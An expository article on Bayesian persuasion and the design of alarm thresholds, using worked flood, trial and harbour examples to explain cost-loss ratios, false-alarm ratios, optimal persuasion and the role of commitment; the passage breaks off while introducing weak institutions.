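# Bayesian Persuasion and the Strategic Choice of Alarm Thresholds

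## When is a warning worth acting on?

Bayesian persuasion is a branch of economic theory that studies how one party can influence another's decision, without lying or paying, by choosing in advance what information the other will get. It is named after Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, because the theory assumes that the audience knows how the information came about and revises its beliefs correctly.

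Bayesian persuasion applies naturally to public warnings. A flood forecaster, a health agency or a company testing a new AI system must decide how much evidence of danger is enough to raise the alarm. The sender is the party that designs and issues the warning, and the receiver is whoever hears it and decides whether to take protective action. Before the evidence arrives, the sender chooses an alarm rule, which sets when the alarm will sound. A sender who badly wants people to act may do best with a rule under which most alarms are false. The explanation uses a few tools that weather forecasters and psychologists developed for warners without that motive.

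### The action threshold

Suppose a town on a river has a 5% chance of a flood each season. This is the base rate, the probability of the hazard before anyone hears a warning. The town council can put up barriers for the season at a cost of 20. The barriers prevent all damage from a flood, which would otherwise be 100.

Suppose the council believes that the chance of a flood this season is q. Leaving the barriers in the shed costs 100 × q on average. Putting them up costs 20 whatever the river does. The barriers are the cheaper choice when 20 is less than 100 × q, that is, when q is above 20%. This is the council's action threshold, the lowest probability at which acting is worth it. Here it equals the cost of protection divided by the loss that protection prevents, a fraction that meteorologists call the cost-loss ratio. (If the barriers stopped only half the damage, they would save 50,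 and the threshold would rise to 20/50, or 40%.)

Without a warning system, the council never puts up the barriers, because the 5% chance of a flood is well below the 20% threshold for acting. Floods then cost the town an average of 5 a season, compared with 20 for putting up the barriers every season. With a perfect forecast, the council would put them up only in the one season in twenty when a flood is coming, at an average cost of 1 a season. A perfect warning system is therefore worth 4 a season to the town, and any real one is worth less.

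Richardson's *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, sets out this cost-loss model, which goes back to the early twentieth century. It scores real forecasts by the share of a perfect forecast's saving that they achieve. For one set of yes-or-no rain forecasts five days ahead, users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 got up to 40% of that saving, while users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. The paper also collects ratios from studies of actual decisions: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchardists, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. The flood town's ratio of 0.2 is higher than all of these, so it needs a higher probability of harm before it acts.

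### A good siren that is usually wrong

Now give the town a river engineer, who reads a gauge before each season. Over 1,000 seasons the readings and the floods line up like this:

| Gauge reading | Seasons with a flood | Seasons without | Chance of flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 25 | 15 | 62.5% |
| High | 15 | 35 | 30% |
| Raised | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| Low | 5 | 855 | 0.6% |

The engineer's siren is either on or off. Suppose it sounds whenever the gauge reads raised or above. It then sounds before 45 of the 50 floods, a hit rate of 90%, and in 95 of the 950 safe seasons, a false-alarm rate of 10%. The false-alarm ratio, which is the share of alarms that no flood follows, is 95 out of 140, or 68%, even though the other two rates look decent.

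The two false-alarm figures differ because they divide the same 95 by different things, the rate by all safe seasons and the ratio by all alarms. Safe seasons outnumber flood seasons nineteen to one, and a tenth of a very large group is bigger than nine-tenths of a small one. Bayes' rule does the same sum in probabilities:

chance of flood after an alarm = (0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.045 / 0.140 ≈ 32%

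The posterior is the probability of the hazard after the receiver takes the warning into account. In a town that flooded every other season, a siren with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate would have a false-alarm ratio of only 10%.

Even specialists confuse the false alarm rate with the false alarm ratio. Barnes, Gruntfest, Hayden and colleagues (2007), in *False alarms and close calls*, give a national "false alarm rate" of 0.76 for American tornado warnings in 2003, meaning that a tornado followed only about one warning in four. Under the Japan Meteorological Agency's (2019) definition, that figure is a ratio, because it divides false alarms by forecast events. Barnes and colleagues later published a corrigendum (2009) titled *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* The difference matters when someone quotes a large number to show that a warner is careless.

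The council should act on a siren that is wrong 68% of the time, because the posterior probability of a flood after an alarm is 32% and the threshold for acting is 20%. If the council obeys every alarm, it pays for barriers 140 times and suffers five unprotected floods, at an average cost of 3.3 a season, compared with 5 if it ignores the siren. In *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note for University College London's Warning Research Centre, Mackie compares this to buying fire insurance, which isn't a mistake just because the house doesn't burn down.

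An alarm is worth acting on, though, only if it raises the odds of a flood enough. Before the siren, those odds are 1 to 19. An alarm multiplies them by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. The council's 20% threshold is odds of 1 to 4, so the multiplier has to be at least 19/4, or 4.75. The siren above multiplies the odds by 9. A siren with the same 90% hit rate but a 20% false-alarm rate would multiply them by only 4.5, and the council would do better to ignore it.

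Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, derives the general form of this condition and shows how it changes as the hazard becomes rarer. It quickly becomes hard to meet. For a flood with a base rate of one in a thousand and the same costs, the multiplier has to be about 250, so a siren with a 90% hit rate could go off in no more than 0.36% of safe seasons. Forecasts also tend to miss a larger share of more extreme events, and Stephenson shows that, in the limit of very rare hazards, a system that beats doing nothing must issue warnings much less often than the hazard strikes.

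He adds that all of this concerns average expense, but a receiver may care more about avoiding a ruinous run of losses. In his worked example, a month of daily forecasts for a hazard that comes about once a month, average loss is lowest at a false-alarm rate of 8%, but the losses of an unusually bad month are lowest at 23%. A town that one flood could bankrupt has good reason to put up with more false alarms than the 20% rule allows.

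### Where an honest warner draws the line

So far the engineer's choice to sound the siren at "raised" has been arbitrary. An engineer who wants only to keep the town's expense down can do better:

| Siren sounds at | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | False-alarm ratio | Average expense per season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high only | 50% | 1.6% | 37.5% | 3.3 |
| High or above | 80% | 5.3% | 55.6% | 2.8 |
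| Raised or above | 90% | 10% | 67.9% | 3.3 |

The middle rule is best for the town. In the first table, a high reading means a 30% chance of flood, which is enough to justify spending 20 on protection, but the 10% chance after a raised reading is not. Even under this rule, most warnings are false alarms. The cost-loss model generalizes the result: a warning is worth issuing when the probability of the event exceeds the receiver's cost-loss ratio.

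Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the cost-loss rule to Aesop's fable. Six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, to protect three sheep worth $200 each. The cost-loss ratio is therefore 60/600, and the boy should shout whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely. His false-alarm ratio (Roulston and Smith call it a rate) could then be as high as 90% without any mistake on his part, though only if he put the chance of a wolf at exactly 10% every time he shouted. The villagers gave up on him at about 67%. A warner's average alarm is more certain than the threshold requires, so the ratio is normally below its maximum. If the boy's probabilities were spread evenly from zero to certainty, 45% of his cries would be false.

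Signal detection theory leads to the same threshold. Engineers developed it in the 1950s to pick out electronic signals from noise, and psychologists later used it to study perception and diagnosis. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, explain it using eye pressure. Eyes with glaucoma tend to have higher pressure than healthy ones, but the two ranges overlap, so a doctor has to pick a cut-off, called the criterion, and any choice will produce some mistakes. Lowering the cut-off raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Only better evidence can improve one rate without worsening the other.

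In their mammography example, a radiologist who has been following up every woman with at least a 5% chance of cancer lowers the cut-off to 2%. The hit rate rises from 80% to 95%, and the false-alarm rate rises from 20% to 50%. Among 2,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer, this would mean finding 15 more cancers and alarming 570 more healthy women. Whether the lower cut-off is better depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a needless biopsy, which accuracy statistics don't measure.

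Swets and colleagues give a formula for the best alarm threshold, which goes back to work in 1954. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it appears when the hazard is coming than when it isn't. The warner should sound the alarm when that ratio exceeds the odds against the hazard, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm relative to the benefit of a hit. In the flood town, the odds against a flood are 19 to 1, a false alarm wastes 20, and a hit saves 80 (the 100 of damage less the 20 for barriers). The threshold is therefore 19 × 20/80, which is 4.75 again. A high reading has a likelihood ratio of about 8 and a raised reading about 2, so the town should warn on a high reading but not on a raised one, as it would under the cost-loss rule.

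An engineer who serves the town applies the 4.75 threshold to each reading and sounds the siren only for readings that meet it. A council that hears only the siren can apply the threshold only to all the alarms taken together. A siren that sounds at "raised or above" fails the engineer's test but passes the council's. An honest engineer therefore has reason to set a higher cutoff for the siren, while a sender with other aims might exploit the council's willingness to act on the current one.

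### A sender who wants action sooner

International health warnings show how such a sender can arise. The World Health Organization declares a "public health emergency of international concern" to get its member states to respond, for instance with quarantine or vaccination. Alizamir, De Véricourt and Wang (2020), in *COVID-19*, point out that the agency has few resources of its own and that its credibility may be its only means of influence. The burden of a quarantine falls on the country that imposes it, while part of the benefit goes to the countries that its travellers would otherwise have infected. A government that weighs only the harm to its own people will therefore want to wait for a higher probability before acting than an agency that counts the harm everywhere.

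This argument rests on incentives, and the organization's actual motives are certainly more mixed. Alizamir and colleagues also list pressures toward silence, including the organization's reliance on China's cooperation in early 2020. In the model in their paper *Warning Against Recurring Risks*, the agency's concern for its reputation is enough to make it exaggerate some threats and play down others. De Véricourt has cautioned that only careful statistical work could show whether such incentives explain the delay over the coronavirus, and that some reasons for disclosing strategically are not bad for society.

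The flood town illustrates the simple version. Suppose that an unprotected flood also washes out the town's fuel depot, causing damage of 150 to villages downstream, which the council ignores. A regional agency has taken over the gauge and the siren. It counts both the town's loss of 100 and the 150 downstream, so it wants the barriers up whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 20/250, or 8%. The council's threshold is still 20%. The two agree on what to do after high and low readings, but after a raised reading, when the chance of a flood is 10%, the agency wants the barriers up and the council does not.

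If the agency published the gauge readings, the council would not put up the barriers at "raised". Suppose the agency instead publishes only a siren, which it sounds at "raised or above", and the council trusts it to keep to that rule. An alarm then means a 32% chance of flood, and the council acts on it. It puts up the barriers in fifty seasons out of a thousand when it would not have done so after seeing the gauge. The town's average expense rises from 2.8 to 3.3 a season, and the villages' losses fall by 0.75. The agency could sound the siren more often still, since 32% is well above the 20% at which the council would stop acting on it.

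## Why can the sender's best alarm be wrong most of the time?

The regional agency could sound more alarms and the council would still act on them, but the agency has no reason to. The only alarms left to add would follow low gauge readings, when the chance of a flood is 0.6%, far below the 8% at which the agency wants the barriers up. Now suppose a contractor takes over the siren and earns a fee each time the council puts up the barriers. The contractor wants them up every season, whether or not a flood is coming. The council knows this, and it also knows exactly how the siren works.

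Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the paper that gave the theory its name, showed that the council has no reason to stop listening. A sender with an obvious motive can still get a fully rational receiver to act more often, and the sender's best strategy can deliberately include a large share of false alarms.

### The prosecutor and the judge

"Bayesian Persuasion" uses a trial as its example. The prosecutor and the judge agree that the defendant is guilty with probability 30%. The judge wants the right verdict and minds both kinds of mistake equally, so she convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Before the evidence comes in, he decides how to investigate: whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run, what to ask an expert witness. He must by law report whatever he finds, and the judge knows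 which investigation he chose and why.

With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because the 30% chance of guilt is below the 50% she needs to convict. With an investigation that always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor's best investigation returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people get a "guilty" result. A judge who sees that result puts the chance of guilt at exactly 50%, so she convicts. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent. Rosenthal (2025) points out in *Data-Driven Persuasion* that with a prosecutor of this kind, half of the people convicted are innocent and no guilty defendant is acquitted.

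The judge reasons correctly. Her beliefs are right on average, and if she knows nothing beyond the word "guilty", she can't do better than convict.

The order of moves matters, and *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019), a review of the field, describes it. The sender picks a rule that links the facts to the messages, and the receiver sees the rule. Chance then determines the facts, the rule produces a message, and the receiver acts on it. The model assumes commitment, meaning that the sender can't depart from the rule once the evidence is in.

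### What limits the sender

The prosecutor can't move the judge's beliefs to any level he likes. An investigation only sorts the same 100 defendants, 30 of them guilty, into groups, so if the share of guilty people is above 30% in one group, it must be below 30% in another. The judge's posteriors, weighted by how often she holds each one, therefore always average to her prior. Here her posterior is 50% in six cases out of ten and zero in the other four, and 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%.

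Kamenica and Gentzkow call this requirement Bayes plausibility and prove that it is the only limit rational updating puts on the sender. Any set of posteriors that averages to the prior can be produced by some rule. In their formula for that rule, the probability of sending a message in a given state is the posterior the message should create for that state, times the overall probability of the message, divided by the prior for that state. For the message "guilty", this gives 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1 for guilty defendants and 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7 for innocent ones.

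The averaging rule also shows how the prosecutor gains. Some results must lower the judge's suspicion, but this doesn't hurt him, because she would already acquit at 30%. The results that raise her suspicion to 50% change the verdict. If she instead chose a sentence length proportional to her belief in the defendant's guilt, and the prosecutor wanted only the longest average sentence, no investigation would help him.

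### The contractor's siren

Assume for now that the contractor knows for certain whether a flood is coming. There are 50 floods in 1,000 seasons. The council acts on an alarm only if at least 20% of alarms come before a flood, so the contractor can sound at most 250 alarms and still have the council act on them. The contractor reaches that maximum by sounding the siren before all 50 floods and in 200 of the 950 safe seasons, picked at random.

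The siren now sounds in a quarter of all seasons, and the council puts up the barriers every time, although 80% of the alarms are false.

The requirement that the receiver, on hearing the alarm, prefers to act is the obedience condition, a term that Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, define for any number of receivers. For a single siren it is short. Write p for the base rate, q for the action threshold and x for the share of safe seasons in which the siren sounds. If the siren never misses a flood, the posterior after an alarm has to reach the threshold:

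p / (p + (1 − p)x) ≥ q

Solving for x gives the highest false-alarm rate the council will tolerate:

x = p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))

For the flood town this is (0.05 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.95), or about 21%. The alarm sounds on a share p/q of all occasions. The posterior after an alarm is q, so the false-alarm ratio is 1 − q. The table applies these formulas to other cases. The base rates in its last two rows are invented, and the threshold for gritting is the cost-loss ratio Richardson reports.

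| Case | Base rate | Action threshold | Share of occasions with an alarm | False-alarm rate | False-alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and prosecutor | 30% | 50% | 60% | 43% | 50% |
| Flood town | 5% | 20% | 25% | 21% | 80% |
| Flood town, rarer floods | 1% | 20% | 5% | 4% | 80% |
| Gritting winter roads | 5% | 12.5% | 40% | 37% | 87.5% |

The base rate affects how often the siren sounds but not the share of alarms that are false. That share is 1 − q, where q is the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. Whenever protection costs less than half the loss, the best siren for a sender like the contractor is therefore wrong more often than right. An honest warner's false-alarm ratio is normally below 1 − q, but a persuading sender deliberately raises it to that limit.

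The town gains nothing from its siren. It puts up the barriers in 250 seasons out of 1,000 at a cost of 20 each time, an average of 5 a season, which is the same as it lost to floods when it had no warnings. Out of every five alarms, one is real and saves the town 80, and four are false and waste 20 each, so the saving and the waste cancel. An engineer with the same knowledge of the river who worked for the town would have cut its average cost to 1 a season.

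The town can't be worse off than with no siren, though. As *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) explains, a rational receiver can always ignore the message and do what she would have done without it. The paper proves the same for the kind of biased receiver it studies. Other people may benefit. The barriers are now up for every flood, which saves the villages downstream an average of 7.5 a season.

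### Reading the answer off a graph

Kamenica and Gentzkow also solve the problem with a graph. The horizontal axis shows the probability the council assigns to a flood, from 0 to 100%. The vertical axis shows the contractor's payoff, which is 1 if the barriers go up and 0 if they stay in the shed. The payoff is 0 until the probability reaches 20%, then jumps to 1 and stays there.

Without a siren, the council's belief stays at 5%, where the contractor's payoff is 0. A siren splits that belief into two, one after an alarm and one after silence, which must average to 5% when weighted by how often each occurs. The contractor's average payoff is the height at 5% of the straight line joining the two points on the graph. The contractor wants the highest such line, which runs from a belief of 0 with payoff 0 to a belief of 20% with payoff 1. The 5% mark is a quarter of the way along this line, so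 the average payoff is 0.25, which is also the share of seasons with an alarm.

Doing the same above every possible belief traces out the concave closure, the lowest curve that never bends upwards and never falls below the sender's payoff. In the flood town, the closure rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the belief goes from 0 to 20%, then stays flat. The sender gains from persuasion wherever the closure lies above the step, which is at any base rate between 0 and 20%. If floods came in 25% of seasons, the council would put up the barriers without any warning, and the contractor would do best to keep the siren switched off.

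This method predates the theory of Bayesian persuasion. Between 1966 and 1968, the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency retained a group of economists that included Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler. One worry was that American negotiating tactics at a series of arms control conferences might give the Russians clues about the American arsenal. Aumann and Maschler modelled this as a long repeated game in which only one player knows the stakes, and drew the same curve to find how much that player should reveal. Kamenica notes that their work stayed within the study of repeated games for half a century.

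### Certain when idle, indifferent when acting

Two features of the contractor's siren carry over to many other problems, as Kamenica and Gentzkow prove.

When the council leaves the barriers in the shed, it is certain that this is the right choice. If the siren stayed silent before any flood, the contractor could do better by sounding it then too, which would add an alarm and make the other alarms more believable. In general, whenever a sender's best rule leads the receiver to the action the sender likes least, the receiver is certain that the action is right for her.

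When the council puts up the barriers, it is indifferent between doing so and not. If it strictly preferred to put them up, the contractor could raise false alarms slightly more often and the council would still act. With rare exceptions, the same is true of any message that leads to an action the sender can't improve on. Kamenica and Gentzkow compare this to a car salesman who tells some customers that a car is not for them. His frankness makes the others readier to buy, and ideally he would bring them just to the point of buying.

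The sender's best alarm leaves the receiver indifferent, and the model assumes that she then does what the sender wants. A real council with nothing to gain from acting might just as easily do nothing. Feng, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Less Rational, More Transparent*, study receivers who are more likely to choose an option the better it is for them, but don't always choose the best one. Such a receiver acts only half the time when indifferent. Their setting is online platforms that want drivers to accept trips or buyers to complete purchases, but the same problem applies to the siren.

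Suppose the council puts up the barriers after only half of the contractor's alarms, so they go up in 12.5% of seasons instead of 25%. The contractor could cut back on false alarms until an alarm means a 25% chance of flood. The alarm would then sound in 20% of seasons, and acting on it would save the council an average of 5 each time. If the council acts nine times out of ten when the saving is that large, the barriers go up in 18% of seasons. This is better for both the contractor and the town, whose average expense falls from 5 to 4.1. The false-alarm ratio drops from 80% to 75%.

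Feng and colleagues prove that this holds generally in their model: the less reliably receivers respond to their own interests, the more the sender should tell them. A rule designed for perfectly rational receivers can give the sender as little as 50% of the payoff possible with knowledge of how rational they were, while the best cautious rule always gives at least 89.96%. So 1 − q is an upper limit that a sensible sender would stay somewhat below. How far below depends on how sharply people respond to small advantages, which can't be derived from the theory.

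Receivers who have their own evidence are also harder to steer. In an example from Bergemann and Morris, a government wants a firm to invest, and the firm has some private information about whether investment will pay off. If that information is right 60% of the time, the government can steer the firm as freely as if it had no information, because evidence that weak would never have changed the firm's decision. At 70% the government has less influence, and it can't steer a firm that already knows the truth at all. A council with a good river-watcher of its own would tolerate fewer false alarms.

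### A sender with only a forecast

The example so far assumes that the contractor knows the future, which no flood forecaster does. Kamenica and Gentzkow's model doesn't depend on this assumption. They point out that its "state of the world" can be the best evidence the sender is able to get, rather than the truth itself.

A contractor who sees only the flood town's gauge readings would sound the siren at "raised or above", which gives 140 alarms in 1,000 seasons. The contractor would then add about a tenth of the low readings at random, until the chance of a flood after an alarm falls to 20%. That makes about 228 alarms, compared with 250 under perfect foresight. The false-alarm ratio is still 80%, and the town's average expense is still 5.

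Choosing safe seasons by lottery looks odd, and a warning agency would struggle to defend it. The lottery is needed only because the evidence comes in a few coarse grades. *Censorship as Optimal Persuasion* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2019) shows that a simple cut-off is enough when the evidence is finer. It also notes that a sender may find it hard to commit to a random rule, whereas outsiders can check afterwards whether she followed a cut-off.

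Here is a version of their basic example. A harbour master can close the port for a day at a cost of 30, which prevents a loss of 100 if a storm comes, so her action threshold is 30%. Each morning a lifeboat service works out the chance of a storm. During the season that chance is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 40%, so it averages 20%, and without warnings she would keep the port open. The lifeboat service bears none of the cost of closing and wants the boats in port whenever there is any chance of a storm.

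An honest warner would sound the alarm whenever the forecast is above 30%. The lifeboat service can use a lower cut-off because the harbour master hears only the alarm, not the forecast. She will close the port if the average forecast behind an alarm is at least 30%. Forecasts from 20% to 40% average 30%, so the service sets its cut-off at 20%.

| | Straight warner | Persuading warner |
|---|---|---|
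| Alarm sounds when the forecast is above | 30% | 20% |
| Share of days with an alarm | 25% | 50% |
| Chance of a storm after an alarm | 35% | 30% |
| False-alarm ratio | 65% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 44% |
| Share of storms that follow an alarm | 44% | 75% |
| Harbour's average expense per day | 18.75 | 20 |

The number of alarms doubles, but the false-alarm ratio rises only from the straight warner's 65% to 70%. The extra alarms come on days when the chance of a storm is between 20% and 30%, so 75% of them are false. They are as numerous as the straight warner's alarms, so the combined ratio is halfway between 65% and 75%. The number of alarms doubles for any threshold above the base rate, provided that the forecasts are spread evenly. The harbour, like the town, pays 20 a day, as it would with no warnings.

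The lifeboat service lowers its cut-off instead of adding alarms at random because a forecast of 29% pulls the average down much less than a forecast of 5%, so it can fit in more alarms by starting with forecasts just below the old cut-off. The all-clear, the message that protective action isn't needed, is still reliable in the sense that a harbour master who hears no alarm knows the forecast was below 20%. Staying open is then the right decision on the evidence, even though a quarter of the storms arrive on those days.

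The sender's limited information restricts how often she can raise the alarm. With perfect foresight, the lifeboat service could have closed the port on two days out of three (20% divided by 30%). The concave closure, drawn for the harbour master's average estimate, gives the same figure, but that plan needs days the service knows are completely safe, and the service never sees a forecast of exactly zero. Kamenica and Gentzkow therefore treat the closure as an upper bound in such cases. The service can close the port on only one day in two.

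### Senders who pay for false alarms

The results so far assume that the sender loses nothing when people protect themselves unnecessarily. Suppose instead that the lifeboat service has to compensate the fishing crews when the port closes, so it wants a closure only when the chance of a storm is above 25%. It will set its cut-off at 25%. The alarm then sounds on 37.5% of days, its false-alarm ratio is 67.5%, and the harbour master strictly prefers to obey it. Her average expense falls to about 19.1, so she now gets some benefit from the alarm.

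However, if the cost were small enough that the service wanted a closure above 5%, 10% or even 19%, it would still use a cut-off of 20%, because the harbour master would ignore its alarms if the cut-off were lower. Kolotilin and colleagues prove more generally that the more weight a sender gives the receiver's interests, the less she hides. They also find that she hides less when she is unsure of the receiver's threshold.

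If the contractor can foresee floods perfectly, a small change in his incentives can abruptly change his best siren. If he earns even a penny from needless barriers, his best siren is wrong 80% of the time. If the council fines him slightly more than his fee for each false alarm, his best siren has no false alarms. The regional agency, which counts the cost of the barriers, would also choose a siren with no false alarms if it could foresee floods, because it disagrees with the council only about doubtful cases and perfect foresight would remove them. A large share of false alarms can therefore come from a sender who profits from protection, an uncertain sender who sets a lower threshold than the receiver, or an honest warner when the precaution is cheap, as in the flood engineer's case.

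If the graph of the sender's payoff bends upwards everywhere (a convex curve), the sender does best by telling the receiver everything, which economists call full disclosure, because spreading the receiver's beliefs out as far as possible raises the sender's average payoff. If the graph bends downwards everywhere, the sender should reveal nothing.

Kamenica and Gentzkow work this out for a lobbyist who can pay for a study that a politician will read. The politician wants to set a policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, at the level that is best for society. The lobbyist's favourite level is a weighted average of the socially best level, with weight α, and some fixed extreme. His payoff falls with the square of the policy's distance from that favourite. Apart from terms that no study can change, his payoff comes to (2α − 1) times the square of the politician's estimate of the socially best level.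 A study doesn't change the average estimate, but it spreads the estimates out, which raises the average of their squares. For example, estimates of 0.2 and 0.8 average 0.5, but their squares average 0.34, against 0.25 for a constant estimate of 0.5.

The lobbyist should therefore pay for the most revealing study possible if α is above one half, and for none if it is below. His best choice depends on how strongly his wishes respond to the evidence, not on how extreme his fixed target is. A lobbyist who wants far stricter rules than society needs should still be open if his wishes respond strongly enough to the evidence. Knowing that a sender is biased in one direction doesn't tell us how strong that response is.

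In this example the lobbyist never commissions a slanted study, although industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the audience may not be fully rational, that lobbyists may be able to distort the results afterwards, or that lobbyists' payoffs may differ from the ones assumed. The contractor's siren fits the third explanation, because the choice is between barriers and no barriers, so the payoff jumps instead of changing smoothly.

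Bringing the two sides' preferences closer together doesn't always make the sender more open, either. Suppose the harbour master's threshold falls from 30% to 25%, bringing her closer to the original lifeboat service, which loses nothing from a closure. The service can now lower its cut-off to 10% and sound the alarm on three days out of four, with a false-alarm ratio of 75%. It gets the closures it wants more often, and she learns less from each alarm.

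In all these examples, the sender treats each occasion as if it were the only one. *Warning Against Recurring Risks* considers an agency that warns the same audience repeatedly. How the agency distorts its warnings depends on its reputation, meaning the audience's belief about how accurate its information is. The agency plays threats down when its reputation is low. When its reputation is high, it sometimes exaggerates them, and does so more as its reputation falls within that range. Full disclosure is best only when its reputation is between the two ranges.

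## What makes an alarm rule believable?

The contractor's siren works only if he keeps to the rule he announced, which has him stay silent in 750 of the 950 safe seasons. But if the council puts up the barriers whenever the siren sounds, an alarm earns him a fee and silence earns him nothing, so he sounds it every season, even when he has looked at the river and knows the season is safe. The council can work this out, so it learns nothing from the alarm, still puts the chance of a flood at 5%, and doesn't put up the barriers. The contractor earns nothing, and the town is back to an average expense of 5.

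A more modest promise, such as never raising a false alarm, wouldn't help him either, because if the council believed it, he would gain just as much by breaking it. Economists call messages like this cheap talk, because the sender loses nothing by sending them and no rule binds him to them. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (Kamenica and Lin, 2025) describes the same problem in the trial example. A prosecutor who can say whatever he likes after seeing the evidence gets no convictions, compared with a 60% conviction rate when he has to report what his chosen investigation finds.

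### Sirens that need no promise

Some senders have no such temptation. The regional agency's best rule is to sound the siren when the gauge reads raised or above. After a low reading, neither the agency nor the council wants the barriers up. A council that knows what the agency cares about can therefore believe the siren even if the agency never promised anything.

Kamenica and Lin prove a general version of this. A rule is a clean partition if the sender always sends the same message in the same circumstances. The agency's rule is one, because each gauge reading leads either to an alarm or to silence. The contractor's isn't, because he chooses his false alarms at random. When there are finitely many circumstances and actions, and leaving aside coincidences in the payoffs, the sender benefits from commitment exactly when none of his best rules is a clean partition.

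Suppose that the sender's best rule is a clean partition. Barring a coincidence, the receiver strictly prefers the action she takes after each message, so a small change in the rule would not change her response. Suppose also that in some circumstance the sender would rather send a different message. Then a rule that occasionally sends that message there would leave her responses unchanged and be better for him than his best rule, which is a contradiction. He therefore never wants to depart from the rule, and gains nothing by promising to follow it.

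Commitment can still be useful if lotteries are banned. Kamenica and Lin point out that a prosecutor who could commit only to clean partitions would order an investigation that reveals the truth. He would win 30% of his cases rather than none.

The result also depends on the number of circumstances being finite. The lifeboat service's forecast can take any value from 0 to 40%, and its 20% cut-off cleanly divides those values into alarm and no alarm. But the service wants the port closed on a 10% morning too, so without commitment it would sound the alarm then. When the harbour master hears the alarm, she is exactly indifferent between closing the port and keeping it open, so the slack that the argument relies on is missing.

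The harbour example also shows how much a small disagreement can matter. If the service wants closures only above 25%, it has no reason to cheat, so it needs no promise. If it wants them above 19%, it will sound the alarm on every forecast above 19%. The average forecast behind an alarm is then 29.5%, and because the harbour master needs 30% to close the port, she ignores every alarm. The service could get the port closed on half of all days if it could commit to staying silent on forecasts between 19% and 20%, but without that commitment it can't get the port closed at all.

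Kamenica and Lin also estimate how often commitment brings no benefit, treating every possible set of payoffs for the two parties as equally likely. This happens in about a quarter of cases when there are two actions and many possible circumstances, and in one in 27 when there are three actions. Real senders' payoffs aren't random draws, so these figures show only that senders like the regional agency aren't extremely rare.

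### Evidence that the sender can't forge

Now suppose the council ignores sirens and accepts only a sealed gauge record, which proves whether a flood is coming. The contractor can withhold the record, but he can't fake it. Economists call this verifiable disclosure. He will publish the record before a flood, because the proof persuades the council to raise the barriers. If he publishes nothing, the council can infer that no flood is coming. The council therefore always knows whether to expect a flood, and the town's average expense falls to 1.

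In this case, commitment would help the contractor and hurt the town. He would promise to publish proof of safety in 750 of the safe seasons and nothing in the other 250 seasons, which include all 50 floods. Silence would then mean a 20% chance of flood, so the council would put up the barriers in those seasons.

| | Seasons with barriers up, out of 1,000 | Town's average expense per season |
|---|---|---|
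| Cheap talk | 0 | 5 |
| Verifiable records, no commitment | 50 | 1 |
| Full commitment, with a siren or with records | 250 | 5 |

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Lizzeri, Frechette and Perego, 2019) builds one model that covers all three cases. In it, a sender with more commitment reveals more if he can fake his messages and less if he can't.

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) separates the commitment assumption in persuasion theory into three: the receiver knows what investigation the sender ran, the sender discloses everything he found, and he can't fabricate results. Arieli and Stewart drop the first two. In their model, a company privately runs as many tests as it can, without the audience knowing how many, and shows only the results it likes. They prove that the company can still do as well as under full commitment if it can always run at least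 one test and the audience has some justifiable response that the company likes no better than the ones it hopes for.

In one example, a product is as likely to be good as bad, and a customer adopts it only if she thinks it is at least 75% likely to be good. Suppose the company can run only one test half the time, two tests a quarter of the time, three an eighth of the time, and so on. It uses a test that every good product passes and that a bad one passes 20% of the time. If the company ran the test only once, a pass would mean an 83% chance that the product is good. But the customer suspects that the company repeated the test until the product passed, so she lowers her estimate to 75%, which is just enough for her to adopt. The company has to use a stricter test because of her suspicion, but it gets as many adoptions as a company that had committed itself in advance.

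The alarm rule is therefore believable mainly because the sender can't fabricate results. Lyu and Suen (2022), in *Information Design in Cheap Talk*, study a sender who publicly commits to an investigation, sees the result in private, and can then say anything about it. If he wants the same action whatever the facts are, he does no better than with cheap talk. The contractor could install an accurate gauge and invite the council to inspect it, but this wouldn't help him if he alone could read the dial.

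Lyu and Suen find that a sender's credibility depends more on how its payoff from an action changes with the facts than on whether the two sides rank the actions in the same order. Barriers give the regional agency a payoff of 230 if a flood follows and -20 otherwise, while the council's payoffs are 80 and -20. Both do better from barriers when a flood comes, so the agency's messages are informative. The contractor, by contrast, earns the same fee whether or not there is a flood.

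### A siren that the contractor can sometimes override

Most real institutions lie between cheap talk and full commitment. Suppose an automatic box sounds the siren by the announced rule, but in some seasons the contractor gets the key and sounds it as he pleases, and the council can't tell when this has happened. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models a sender who announces how an institution will report and then, with some known probability, gets to write the report himself.

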